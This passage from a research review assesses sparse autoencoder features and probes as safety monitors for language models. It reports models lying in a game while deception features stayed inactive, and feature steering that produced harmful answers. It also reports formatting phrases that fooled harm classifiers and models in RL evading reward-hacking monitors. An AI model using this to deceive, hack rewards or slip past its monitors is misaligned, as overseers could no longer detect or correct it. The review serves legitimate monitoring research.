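They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it requires the main feature to be completely inactive and a single other feature to take its place. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, notes that several features often represent the concept together. Its example is a "starts with S" feature that is active on 95% of words that start with S and inactive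 on an arbitrary 5%. Researchers still test new SAE designs for absorption. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the first-letter test and extends it to families of concepts.

A safety monitor might rely on a general deception feature that is inactive when a model fakes test results, because a narrower feature for faked results has absorbed it. The information is still in the SAE, so a classifier that reads many features could recover it. An alarm based only on the general feature would miss the cases that have their own narrower features.

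How well a feature fits its label also depends on how many features are active. In the spelling tests, features in sparser SAEs tended to have high precision and low recall, while those in denser SAEs tended to have low precision and high recall. No SAE's best feature performed as well as a linear probe.

### Inactive during a lie

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether deception features were active when models lied. They adapted the board game Secret Hitler, gave each model the role of the hidden leader, and had the other players ask which side it was on. All 38 models lied at least once. They then used SAEs for Gemma to examine some of these lies. Features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the lies examined. Only one feature, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably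 active.

This study was small, with 2 to 30 trials per model, and the models lied as part of a game. A model may represent bluffing on request differently from deceiving a user in earnest, in which case the features should have been inactive. But the labels were not restricted to earnest deception, so an operator who trusted them would have expected the features to activate.

The same study also reports a success, which I would discount more heavily.

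One study compared responses in which a model carried out an insider trade with responses in which it refused, and the average feature activations for the two groups formed separate clusters. The features that differed most had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". A response that makes a trade naturally contains more trading language than a refusal, so the clusters may reflect the content of the responses rather than deception.

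### Missing concepts and leftover information

Some concepts have no feature of their own. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. Their results suggest that an SAE would need roughly a billion live features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. A combination of broader features can still identify such a concept. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City, but an operator reading one label at a time would miss the concept.

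Other information never reaches the features and stays in the reconstruction error. Researchers can gauge how much this matters by replacing a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and testing how well the model still predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at one layer, with the best SAEs of the time, reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that the basic point seemed right, but that it is hard to convert the drop in performance into an amount of computation accurately. A monitor doesn't cause this drop because it leaves the model's activations unchanged, but the features evidently lack a good deal of the information the model uses to choose its next word.

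The features can also depend on the training run. SAE training starts from random weights, and if an SAE has room for only two of three equally common concepts, different runs may leave out different ones. If Peng and colleagues are right that SAEs learn the most common concepts first, features should vary least between runs for those concepts and most for the rare ones that matter to a safety monitor. *Case Study*, an online assessment of SAE features, rates the typical feature as weakly supported and gives higher ratings to features that replicate and that change a model's behavior.

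A sensible-sounding label is not good evidence either. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They tested many brain regions without correcting for chance, so activity in some regions seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes similar results in AI, where SAEs and other methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. An operator can test for this problem by labelling features from a randomly initialised copy of the model. If those labels score as well as the ones from the trained model, the scores are little evidence that the trained model's labels are correct.

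### Switching features up and down

Templeton and colleagues tested their labels causally. When they raised the unsafe-code feature to five times its highest observed value, Sonnet wrote code with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw. Raising the secrecy feature by the same factor made Sonnet plan to lie to the user. The researchers had chosen the labels by reading passages, so these experiments tested the labels' predictions in new situations.

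But a model never activates a feature at five times its maximum on its own, and a feature can pass this test while missing many instances of its concept. The most active features also may not be the ones the model is using. Given a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, Sonnet relied on features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers, which ranked 97th and 70th by activity, so an operator who read only the ten most active features would have missed both.

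Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, show how much a causal result can depend on the comparison. They tested whether removing SAE features changes a model more precisely than dense steering, which pushes activations along one direction without using an SAE. They computed a refusal direction for Gemma-2-9B by subtracting its average activation on harmful prompts it answered from its average on prompts it refused. They then switched off the SAE features closest to that direction and measured the intervention's effectiveness by how often the model gave a coherent, harmful answer to a prompt it would normally refuse.

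When Luo and colleagues applied both methods at the same layer, the dense method produced more harmful answers than the SAE, even when they limited it to directions available to the SAE. In their initial comparison, the SAE had produced between 6.6 and 10.4 percentage points more harmful answers for the same total change in activations, but the dense method had spread its change across every layer, while the SAE had concentrated its change in one.

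| Relative change per token | SAE features off | Dense steering, same layer | Dense steering, limited to SAE directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.16 | 13.5% | 17.0% | 14.2% |
| About 0.20 | 16.3% | 22.1% | 20.0% |
| About 0.31 | 20.9% | 49.6% | 41.4% |

The SAE kept a large advantage on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B, but it was compared only with dense steering across all layers, so those results may have the same flaw. Dense steering also did better at making Gemma-2-9B safer. When harmful answers were reduced from 91% to 30%, the model's score on a school mathematics test fell by 3 percentage points with dense steering and by 19 with SAE features.

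Automatic judges can make a causal test look successful when the model has merely broken down. When 1,600 features were switched off in Gemma-2-2B, one judge classified 47.7% of the answers as harmful. A second judge, which checked whether the answer did what the prompt asked, classified 0.8% as harmful.

These experiments test control of a model, and a feature can be good for detecting a behavior without being good for controlling it. The feature most closely associated with refusal differed by 1.83 standard deviations between prompts that Gemma refused and prompts that it answered. If both groups followed normal distributions with equal spread, that difference would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.90 (a rough figure, since feature activations are often zero). Yet switching the feature off produced harmful answers in at most 4% of cases. DeLeeuw and colleagues also adjusted more than 100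 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B without stopping it from lying. That result is evidence against using the features to prevent lies, but it is only weak evidence about whether they could detect lies.

### Would neurons be better?

If SAE features have these faults, an operator might prefer to label the model's own neurons. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These shares depend on what counts as one function and how many weak activations are included.

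Cammarata's main argument against superposition comes from InceptionV1, an old image model whose last layer had seemed almost impossible to interpret. After ordinary improvements to its architecture that left its size and training data unchanged, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If the original had mixed unrelated concepts because it had too few neurons, the improved version should have done the same. Smaller versions also kept unrelated concepts separate. Their neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car.

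Neurons avoid several of the failures above. They are part of the model, so they do not vary between SAE training runs, and there is no sparsity penalty to cause absorption. Their labels can still be wrong. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that promotes the word "John", but its automatic description does not mention John. Tigges and colleagues report that neuron descriptions predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron will be active in a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, and the hard cases for a monitor are harmless passages that resemble harmful ones.

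The case for SAEs begins with Templeton and colleagues' 2024 comparison of Sonnet's features with its neurons. For 82% of the features they sampled, they found no neuron in the preceding layers with a correlation above 0.3, so the SAE was not simply copying neurons. Randomly chosen features were also easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons, but this finding is less persuasive now because the neurons were judged only by what activates them, not by what they contribute to the output.

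A stronger argument for SAEs is that they give a shorter list to read. According to inneratom-ai, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged, while Sonnet's SAEs used fewer than 300 features per token. The comparison is biased toward the SAEs because they cover only one layer and lose much more information, but a person can read 300 labels. An SAE trained on the residual stream also captures information that attention has moved from earlier tokens, which a list of MLP neurons includes only indirectly.

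Researchers have not settled how well labels for neurons or SAE features hold up on the unusual text that a safety monitor most needs to handle. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether Goodfire's neuron results would hold on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns the model has never seen. A similar question applies to the Sonnet SAEs, because their training data included no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users.

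If Cammarata is right, a developer could start labelling neurons as soon as a new model is ready. Comparing a model's neurons before and after further training could also expose changes in behavior, and Shone and Dunlap found that this helped an auditor discover hidden ones. But if the defenders of SAEs are right, an alarm for one concept would often have to combine many neurons.

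## Benchmarks of sparse autoencoder probes against other classifiers

An SAE probe is a classifier trained on many SAE features. It can learn from examples which features matter, so an operator does not have to trust the label on any single feature. The direct alternative is a linear probe on raw activations, which needs the same labelled examples. In comparisons published since 2024, SAE probes have sometimes done better, but often because the other classifier was weaker than it needed to be.

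### An early advantage

In October 2024, Anthropic published one of the first comparisons, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts on topics related to bioweapons. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on other synthetic prompts and on prompts written by people. One of their SAEs had a million features and took its input from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They added extra biology text to its training data so that it would learn more detailed biology features.

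When the SAE probe used each feature's highest value across the prompt, it did slightly better than a probe on raw activations on the synthetic prompts and slightly worse on the human-written ones. The gap was most striking on synthetic prompts that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or rewritten in base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. On these prompts, the SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.90 for the probe on raw activations.

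Bricken and colleagues asked readers to treat these results as preliminary and called raw activations a strong baseline. In a side experiment, they trained a classifier on the SAE's reconstruction error alone, and it did about as well as the others. They guessed that the sparsity penalty had shrunk the features, leaving part of each one in the error. Whatever the cause, a task that a classifier can solve from the reconstruction error alone is a poor test of whether an SAE has found the right concepts.

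### Pooling and the strength of the baseline

Bricken and colleagues also put the raw-activation baseline at a disadvantage by max-pooling each entry of the activation vector separately across the prompt. As a result, only the SAE probe could use information from the whole prompt in a sensible way.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with five methods that used raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on a compressed version of the activation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. Most of their experiments used Gemma-2-9B, with published SAEs of about 16,000, 131,000 and one million features. For each SAE probe,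 they kept the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two answers and fitted a logistic regression to them.

When every classifier read only the last token, the SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. The researchers then took 60 of the datasets and max-pooled the SAE features across the whole prompt, which raised the win rate to 19.6%. Finally, they gave the baseline its own way to use the whole prompt, an attention-pooled probe:

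score = Σ a_t (x_t · v), where a_t = exp(x_t · q) / Σ exp(x_s · q)

Here x_t is the activation at token t, and both sums run over all the tokens. Training sets the directions v and q. As in an ordinary linear probe, v determines what the probe detects, while q determines how much weight each token gets. Suppose a prompt has three tokens, with x_t · v equal to 0, 0 and 4 and x_t · q equal to 0, 0 and 3. The third token gets about 91% of the weight, so the score is 3.6, compared with 1.3 for a plain average. Adding this baseline to the comparison lowered the SAE probes' win rate to 8.7%, eliminating nearly two thirds of their gain from pooling.

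Two more favorable studies have the same weakness. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported that SAE probes beat raw activations on safety-related datasets. They used the entire dictionary, pooled it across tokens, and recorded only whether each feature was active. Mallagundla and Patel add that the features transferred from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to a 9-billion-parameter one. But Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the baselines in Gallifant's study used a single token. They also tried recording only whether features were active and found no significant difference.

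In the other study, Tillman and Mossing at OpenAI used an SAE with about 512,000 features on a version of GPT-4o. The four tasks were detecting harassment, detecting violence, judging whether a film review was positive, and recognising when the model had answered a factual question wrongly. For the last task, they used SimpleQA, a set of questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4o. They sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time.

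Max-pooled SAE probes beat ordinary linear probes on several of these tasks, and Tillman and Mossing note that their results are more favorable to SAEs than those of Kantamneni and colleagues. But the raw-activation probes Tillman and Mossing tested used either the last token or the highest value of each activation entry across tokens. Without an attention-pooled probe for comparison, we can't tell how much of the advantage came from the SAE and how much from reading more tokens.

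### Few examples and wrong labels

An SAE probe should be most likely to beat other classifiers when labelled examples are scarce, because the SAE has already narrowed the choice of directions. Kantamneni and Engels at first believed they had confirmed this, and reported it in a post called *SAE Probing: What Is It Good For? Absolutely Something!*, based on more than 60 datasets. SAE probes won 27% of the comparisons overall and 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. When the researchers flipped 30% of the training labels, SAE probes won on more than 40% of datasets.

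Kantamneni and Engels added a correction to the top of an earlier post a few months after publishing it, saying that SAE probes were not a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say they had wanted SAEs to win, but one promising result after another vanished when they looked hard for a good baseline. Some of the early wins on noisy datasets had come from comparing methods by their scores on the test set. When they had to choose a method in advance, using only a separate validation set, they could not reliably tell when the SAE probe would be better, so those wins were probably luck.

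Choosing the best of several probes by test score can produce a large apparent improvement by chance. Suppose ten SAE probes each have a true AUROC of 0.80, and the limited size of the test set adds an independent random error to each score with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of the ten will score about 0.83 on average, so someone who reports that score will seem to have found an improvement of 0.03.

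For the full paper, Kantamneni and colleagues compared two hypothetical practitioners, one with only the five baseline methods and the other with SAE probes as well. Each picks the method that scores best on validation data, and their scores on the test set are then compared. With plenty of balanced data, the second practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse on average. The researchers then varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. At some settings the second practitioner chose SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, but never scored meaningfully better on average.

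This design slightly disadvantages SAEs, because having more methods to choose from also means more chances to choose badly. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that the best SAE probe also lost to the baselines in a direct comparison. For wrong labels they used only a direct comparison, since wrong labels would also corrupt the validation data, and found no meaningful advantage for the SAE probe there either. Their choice of layer 20, where the baselines did best, may also have disadvantaged SAEs. An SAE might have a clean feature for some concept at another layer, and a badly chosen layer would hurt a probe limited to 16 features more than one that can combine thousands of weak signals.

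Tillman and Mossing found that a method they call prompted probing, which doesn't need an SAE, helps when examples are scarce. They put the passage in a prompt, followed it with a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and trained a linear probe on the model's activations at the last token, before the model answered. The question presumably concentrates information about violence at that token, where the probe can use it. This was broadly the most data-efficient method they tried. With many examples, max-pooled SAE probes did about as well, and combining the two methods gave little further improvement.

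Prompted probing takes more compute because the model has to process the passage again. Placing the question after the passage limits the extra compute when there are several things to monitor, since the model can process the passage once and then each short question separately. An operator with enough compute for this could also skip the probe and compare how likely the model is to answer "yes" or "no". This method needs no labelled examples, and Tillman and Mossing found it a strong baseline, although every kind of probe did much better at recognising the model's own wrong answers. Adding up to 32 labelled examples to the prompt did not help, and it tended to make the results worse for harassment and violence.

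Tillman and Mossing also mention a risk specific to asking a model to monitor its own outputs. The model might conceal problems in them, and the monitoring question could cue it to do so. SAE probes and ordinary linear probes don't give the model this cue because they use activations from the original exchange. The risk is hypothetical for now, and the good results on wrong answers suggest that GPT-4o was not concealing problems.

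### New languages and new jailbreaks

A deployed monitor will encounter attacks that were not in its training data, so its performance under distribution shift may matter more than any of the scores above. There was reason to expect SAE probes to do better here. A linear probe can use thousands of small quirks in the training data, whereas a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should have to rely on the concept itself.

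Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this argument in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. The task was to recognise harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, whether or not they contained a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around a model's refusals. The training data combined harmful requests from one public dataset with ordinary instructions from another, and the researchers added four kinds of jailbreak to the harmful requests. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking the model to count the words in a harmful request.

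For the shifted test, the researchers took 3,850 prompts from other datasets, added two jailbreaks that the classifiers had not seen, and disguised harmless prompts in new ways, such as asking for a harmful text to be repeated in capitals. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the familiar data and 0.999 on the shifted data, which surprised the researchers.

The SAE probes did worse than the linear probe. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data well. A probe on about 20 features could, and it was near perfect on new examples from the same distribution, but its performance fell noticeably more than the linear probe's on the shifted data. The researchers had predicted that the SAE probes would do better.

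To find out whether the SAE was losing information, the team trained linear probes on its reconstruction of each activation. These probes could use all the directions available to an ordinary probe, so they were not limited to a few features. The SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly on the shifted data. Using the reconstruction lowered performance by only 0.002 on familiar test data, but by 0.048 on the shifted data. If these figures are AUROCs, as the team's other scores are, the ordinary linear probe ranked about one in 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in the wrong order on the shifted data, and using the reconstruction raised that to about one in 20.

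Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes did worse than logistic regression on raw activations in most of their eight tests with shifted data. One of their tasks was to detect the phrase "living room", which an SAE feature did almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the texts into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase.

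Tillman and Mossing tested harassment and violence detectors under two shifts, from English to other languages and between single messages and conversations. The SAE probes did worse in two of the four cases than linear probes that had done equally well on the original data. The change of language was the main cause. Prompted probes matched or beat the linear probes in all four cases.

These results conflict with those of Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that features had their largest advantage in translation. The text used to train each SAE may explain the difference. Kantamneni and Engels attribute their failures to Gemma SAEs trained mostly on English, while Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on a mixture that was up to 90% biology data, the subject of the test. The difference may also be due to chance, because the Anthropic result comes from one dataset and was reported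 without a margin of error. No study has varied the SAE's training languages while keeping everything else fixed, so the conflict is unresolved.

Dictionary size and SAE design probably matter less than training data. Kantamneni and colleagues found that increasing the dictionary from 16,000 features to a million made little difference, though SAEs with more active features per token did better. They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was well within the noise. The DeepMind team closed about half the gap to the linear probe by continuing to train its SAEs on real chat conversations.

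### DeepMind changes its priorities

After these experiments, the DeepMind team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. The team wrote that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably invested too much in them. It still expected SAEs to be helpful for exploring mysterious failures, and it thought research into the causes of absorption and other known faults was worthwhile.

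Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disputed what the experiment had tested. Marks argued in an exchange with the team that even a perfect SAE, with a clear feature for every concept, might not produce better classifiers under distribution shift. In Marks's view, the experiment tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts. If it doesn't, that is a fact about classification and a disappointment for interpretability in general.

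A member of the team replied that the probing result was only one of several reasons for the decision. Other attempts to find practical uses had also failed, SAEs had shown faults such as absorption and missing features, and most of the successes seemed contrived or involved discovery. If a linear probe can detect harmful intent and an SAE can't, that counts against using SAEs for that task.

Marks is right that a sparse probe's failure does not show that the SAE is flawed. The team suggested that "harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few basic concepts, in which case the probe would have failed even with a perfect SAE. But this does not explain the results for the probes on reconstructed activations. Those probes could use every direction and still lost accuracy on the shifted data, so the SAE must have removed useful information.

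Marks thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones a classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried a small version of this with a language model in place of a person. They gave OpenAI's o1 descriptions of the top eight features for a task and told it to rank them by relevance, placing lower any that would fail after the shift. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but on a third task the classifier needed all eight. The gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift. For "living room", the top-ranked feature had a sensible description but did not respond to French.

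DeepMind's change of direction went beyond SAEs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., December 2025) describes how the team moved over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now chooses problems that stand in the way of a good outcome from advanced AI and suit its particular skills, and it checks its progress on them with experiments. SAEs can still have a place in this program, and DeepMind released its Gemma 3 SAEs in the same month.

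### Smaller classifiers and cleaner data

Mallagundla and Patel used these newer SAEs in their November 2026 study of topic monitoring. They trained three types of network: a recurrent network (GRU) that keeps a running summary of the text so far, a convolutional network (ConvNeXt) that reads a window of recent tokens, and a transformer. Each network received either SAE features or raw activations from ten layers. The table gives F1 scores on the larger model, Gemma 3 4B, with each network's parameter count in brackets.

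| Network | 150 fixed features per layer | 150 strongest features for each token | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 96.4% (2.1M) | 92.4% (42.5M) | 96.3% (20.7M) |
| ConvNeXt | 95.5% (3.6M) | 97.1% (17.0M) | 97.5% (9.7M) |
| Transformer | 95.0% (1.4M) | 94.0% (14.9M) | 94.9% (7.6M) |

Two of the networks matched the accuracy of those using raw activations, at a fraction of the size, when given a fixed set of features chosen for how much their activity differed between topics. ConvNeXt lost two points of accuracy. Using the strongest features for each token recovered most of that loss, but those features vary from token to token, so the network needs an input for every feature that might appear. This made it larger than the network using raw activations, which was still slightly more accurate. The reduction in size therefore depends on knowing which features to keep, which Mallagundla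 and Patel learned from labelled examples.

The difference in size may not matter much to a company that already runs a model with billions of parameters. It is more useful that people can inspect an SAE probe. Bricken and colleagues built simple decision trees on their SAE features. The trees were less accurate than logistic regression, but someone could read a small tree from top to bottom and see which features had led to an alarm.

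Inspecting the features a classifier relies on proved useful for finding faults in training data. Bricken and colleagues noticed that their sparse autoencoder classifier treated a feature for academic formatting instructions as strong evidence that a prompt was harmless, because prompts with such instructions usually were harmless in the synthetic data. They added phrases that activate the feature, such as a request for a 150-word abstract with keywords in italics, to 300 harmful prompts, and the classifier labeled almost all of them harmless. The same phrases also fooled the classifier trained on raw activations, which had learned the same shortcut from the same data, though nobody could see the shortcut by inspecting that classifier. When the researchers instead looked for a weakness in the raw classifier's largest weights, they came up with phrases like "Thanks so much for your help!",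 which didn't fool either classifier very often.

The DeepMind team similarly found that one of its best SAE features for recognising harmful prompts seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could do well by looking at punctuation. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before running its main comparison. An SAE therefore contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score, since the probe might also have learned to rely on question marks if trained on the original data.

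Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods can also do much of the job of finding shortcuts in a dataset. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, they found that the SAE feature that best distinguished the two responded mainly to punctuation, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a period. They later ran an ordinary linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and found that it also scored highest on punctuation. Kantamneni and Engels still thought the SAE made such shortcuts considerably easier to find. They also suspected that the simpler method would miss a shortcut that ranked only second or third among the things a probe had learned, because a linear probe combines everything into one score.

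Feature descriptions can also be misleading. The best single feature for recognising places in Italy had an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone cleaning a dataset needs to read the passages that activate a feature before deciding that the feature reflects a fault in the data.

### Known concepts and labelled content

All these benchmarks use concepts that were named and labelled in advance. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) think the distinction between known and unknown concepts explains why the literature on SAEs seems contradictory. In the studies with negative results, researchers test whether SAEs help them act on a concept they already have, while in many of the positive ones they use SAEs to discover concepts, such as what makes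 a headline popular. Classification benchmarks cannot measure how useful SAEs are for discovery. The shortcuts described above are small examples of such discovery, since nobody was looking for academic formatting.

Marks sees a further use between the two. Sometimes people know exactly what they are worried about but cannot collect examples that isolate it. For example, a model might tell users what it believes or what they expect to hear, and in ordinary data these are usually the same. Someone who understood the autoencoder's features could in principle exclude the wrong ones without such examples. One commenter doubted that this situation would arise often, because a developer could put the same effort into creating better data. The benchmarks can't resolve this question because the researchers had the labels they needed in each one.

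In its account of an SAE monitor it built with the Japanese company Rakuten, Goodfire argues that evaluations have mostly used clean labels and little distribution shift, and so may underestimate SAEs. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the question, and its criticism is only partly fair. Kantamneni and colleagues tested noisy labels by flipping up to half of them, and the DeepMind team tested distribution shift by changing both the datasets and the jailbreaks, but none of these experiments used live traffic.

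The test sets also contain a much higher proportion of positive examples than live traffic would. In Tillman and Mossing's data, 29% of the test passages for harassment and 43% of those for violence were positive. A small difference in AUROC between two probes on such data is weak evidence of which one would produce fewer false alarms in live traffic.

The largest gap for safety monitoring is that nearly all the tasks concern the content of text. The 113 datasets cover topics such as politicians, news headlines, grammar, diseases and athletes, and the other tasks involve harmful prompts, business topics or the tone of a film review. SimpleQA comes closest to testing something about the model itself. Its right and wrong answers can look equally plausible, so the probe seems to pick up some sign of the model's knowledge. But a wrong answer may be an honest mistake, and detecting deception would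 be a harder and more relevant test. The DeepMind team cites one early study, by Apollo Research, in which linear probes also beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

### Choosing a classifier

The usual advice is not to use an SAE for a concept known in advance. Mallagundla and Patel cite Goodfire's *A Practical Guide to Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) for this recommendation, which carries some weight because Goodfire has built SAE monitors for customers. Mallagundla and Patel's own topics were known in advance, and their results mostly agree with the recommendation.

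An operator with labelled examples should start with a linear probe, and add attention pooling if the evidence could be anywhere in a long text. Prompted probing is better if examples are scarce and there is enough compute for a second pass through the model. Tillman and Mossing also recommend SAE probes to developers who have plenty of examples and enough compute to train an SAE, but not enough for extra computation on each request. That advice would be more convincing if they had tested an attention-pooled probe, which adds just as little computation per request and needs no SAE.

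A monitor may not need to use activations at all. Tillman and Mossing report that a much smaller model, fine-tuned for moderation on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly exceeded their best methods on harassment and violence, though they present this as an anecdote rather than a controlled result. For content moderation, where large labelled datasets exist, a small text classifier may be enough.

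An SAE can still be useful while the monitor is being built. Before training a linear probe, the operator can run the training examples through an SAE, list the features that differ most between harmful and harmless examples, and look for any that are unrelated to harm, such as a feature for question marks. The DeepMind team points out that the SAE does not have to come from the monitored model, because the faults it reveals are in the data. A published SAE for a small open model would do.

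## Experiments on models made to misbehave

Nearly all the benchmarks above test whether a classifier can identify what a text is about. To test whether a monitor can detect a model's own misconduct, researchers usually have to make a model misbehave, either by fine-tuning it on bad examples or by writing a prompt that invites misconduct. Because they know what fault they introduced, they can check whether the monitor detects it.

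### Detecting reward hacking with SAE features

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task's measure without doing the task its designers intended. For example, a model whose summaries earn points for containing certain keywords might just list the keywords. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tried to detect reward hacking with SAEs while a model was still writing.

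The experiments used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Falcon, Llama and Qwen families. Each model had two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how it behaves. The hack adapter was trained on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit weaknesses in how a task is scored. The control adapter was trained on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers.

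The researchers then recorded activations at each of the last four layers while the adapted models wrote. For each layer they trained an SAE with 8,000 features on activations from both adapters. They put the features on a common scale and compressed them with principal component analysis, which replaces many values with a smaller number of combinations that keep most of the variation. Finally, they trained a logistic regression at each layer to tell the hack adapter's activations from the control adapter's. This gives a probability p for every token t at every layer ℓ, and the monitor averages these over the tokens T and then over the layers L:

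P(hack) = (1/|L|) Σ_ℓ (1/|T|) Σ_t p_tℓ

If the averages at the four layers are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 0.65, and the monitor would flag the response because the score is above the alarm threshold of 0.5. When the model writes out its reasoning before answering, the monitor uses only the reasoning tokens.

Two of these choices have drawbacks. Each principal component mixes many features, so an operator can't easily see which feature set off an alarm, and being able to see this is one of the main reasons to use an SAE. Averaging over tokens can also dilute a short hack until the score falls below the threshold. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports a related problem with probes on raw activations. Probes that averaged over tokens, or read only the last one, were very sensitive to response length, and models in training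 easily evaded them as their responses grew longer.

To test the monitor, Wilhelm and colleagues compared its decisions with GPT-4o's judgments of whether each answer gamed the evaluation. They trained further adapters on mixtures of the two datasets, which were new to the monitor. The table gives F1 scores for answers written without reasoning.

| Share of reward-hacking data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
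|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% (hack) | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

A monitor that flagged every answer from the hack adapter, regardless of content, could match some of these scores. Its recall would be 1 and its precision would equal π, the share of answers that GPT-4o judged to be hacks, so its F1 score would be 2π/(1 + π). That gives Llama's 0.961 if 92% of the answers were judged to be hacks, and Qwen's 0.784 if 64% were. On the control adapter, GPT-4o and the tested monitor presumably found no hacks, so the score of 1.000 shows only that the monitor raised no false alarms.

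### Detecting the behavior or the fine-tuned version

The labels used to train the classifier make this a real concern. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study of reward hacking in code, points out that Wilhelm's labels record which version of the model wrote a response. If the hack adapter gives an honest answer, the classifier is therefore still trained to classify it as a hack.

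Fine-tuning can leave a trace in a model's activations even when the model processes text unrelated to that training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original on random web text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. When they added this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it answered unrelated questions, the model wrote text that resembled its fine-tuning data. A classifier meant to detect reward hacking could learn to recognise a trace like this instead.

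The results from the mixed-data adapters partly address the objection. As the share of reward-hacking data increased, the monitor's average probability rose steadily for Falcon and Llama and levelled off for Qwen. The monitor had therefore learned something more general than the quirks of two training runs. But a classifier that measured how much of the School of Reward Hacks dataset a model had trained on would produce the same rising curve.

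The F1 scores on the mixed adapters are better evidence, because they depend on judgments of individual answers. The trace may also be weaker in these models. Minder and colleagues found that adding one unrelated example for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened it considerably, and in the 5% adapter, ordinary examples outnumber reward hacks by 19 to 1. But a classifier trained specifically to separate the two adapters might detect a trace too faint for Minder's methods. Wilhelm and colleagues did not report a more direct test, which would take several answers from one adapter to the same prompt and check whether the monitor scores the hacks above the honest answers.

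They also reported no baseline on raw activations. They varied the number of principal components, and using more generally helped, but every version of the classifier used SAE features. The experiment is therefore no evidence that the SAE was better than a linear probe, or even that it was needed.

### When the signal appears

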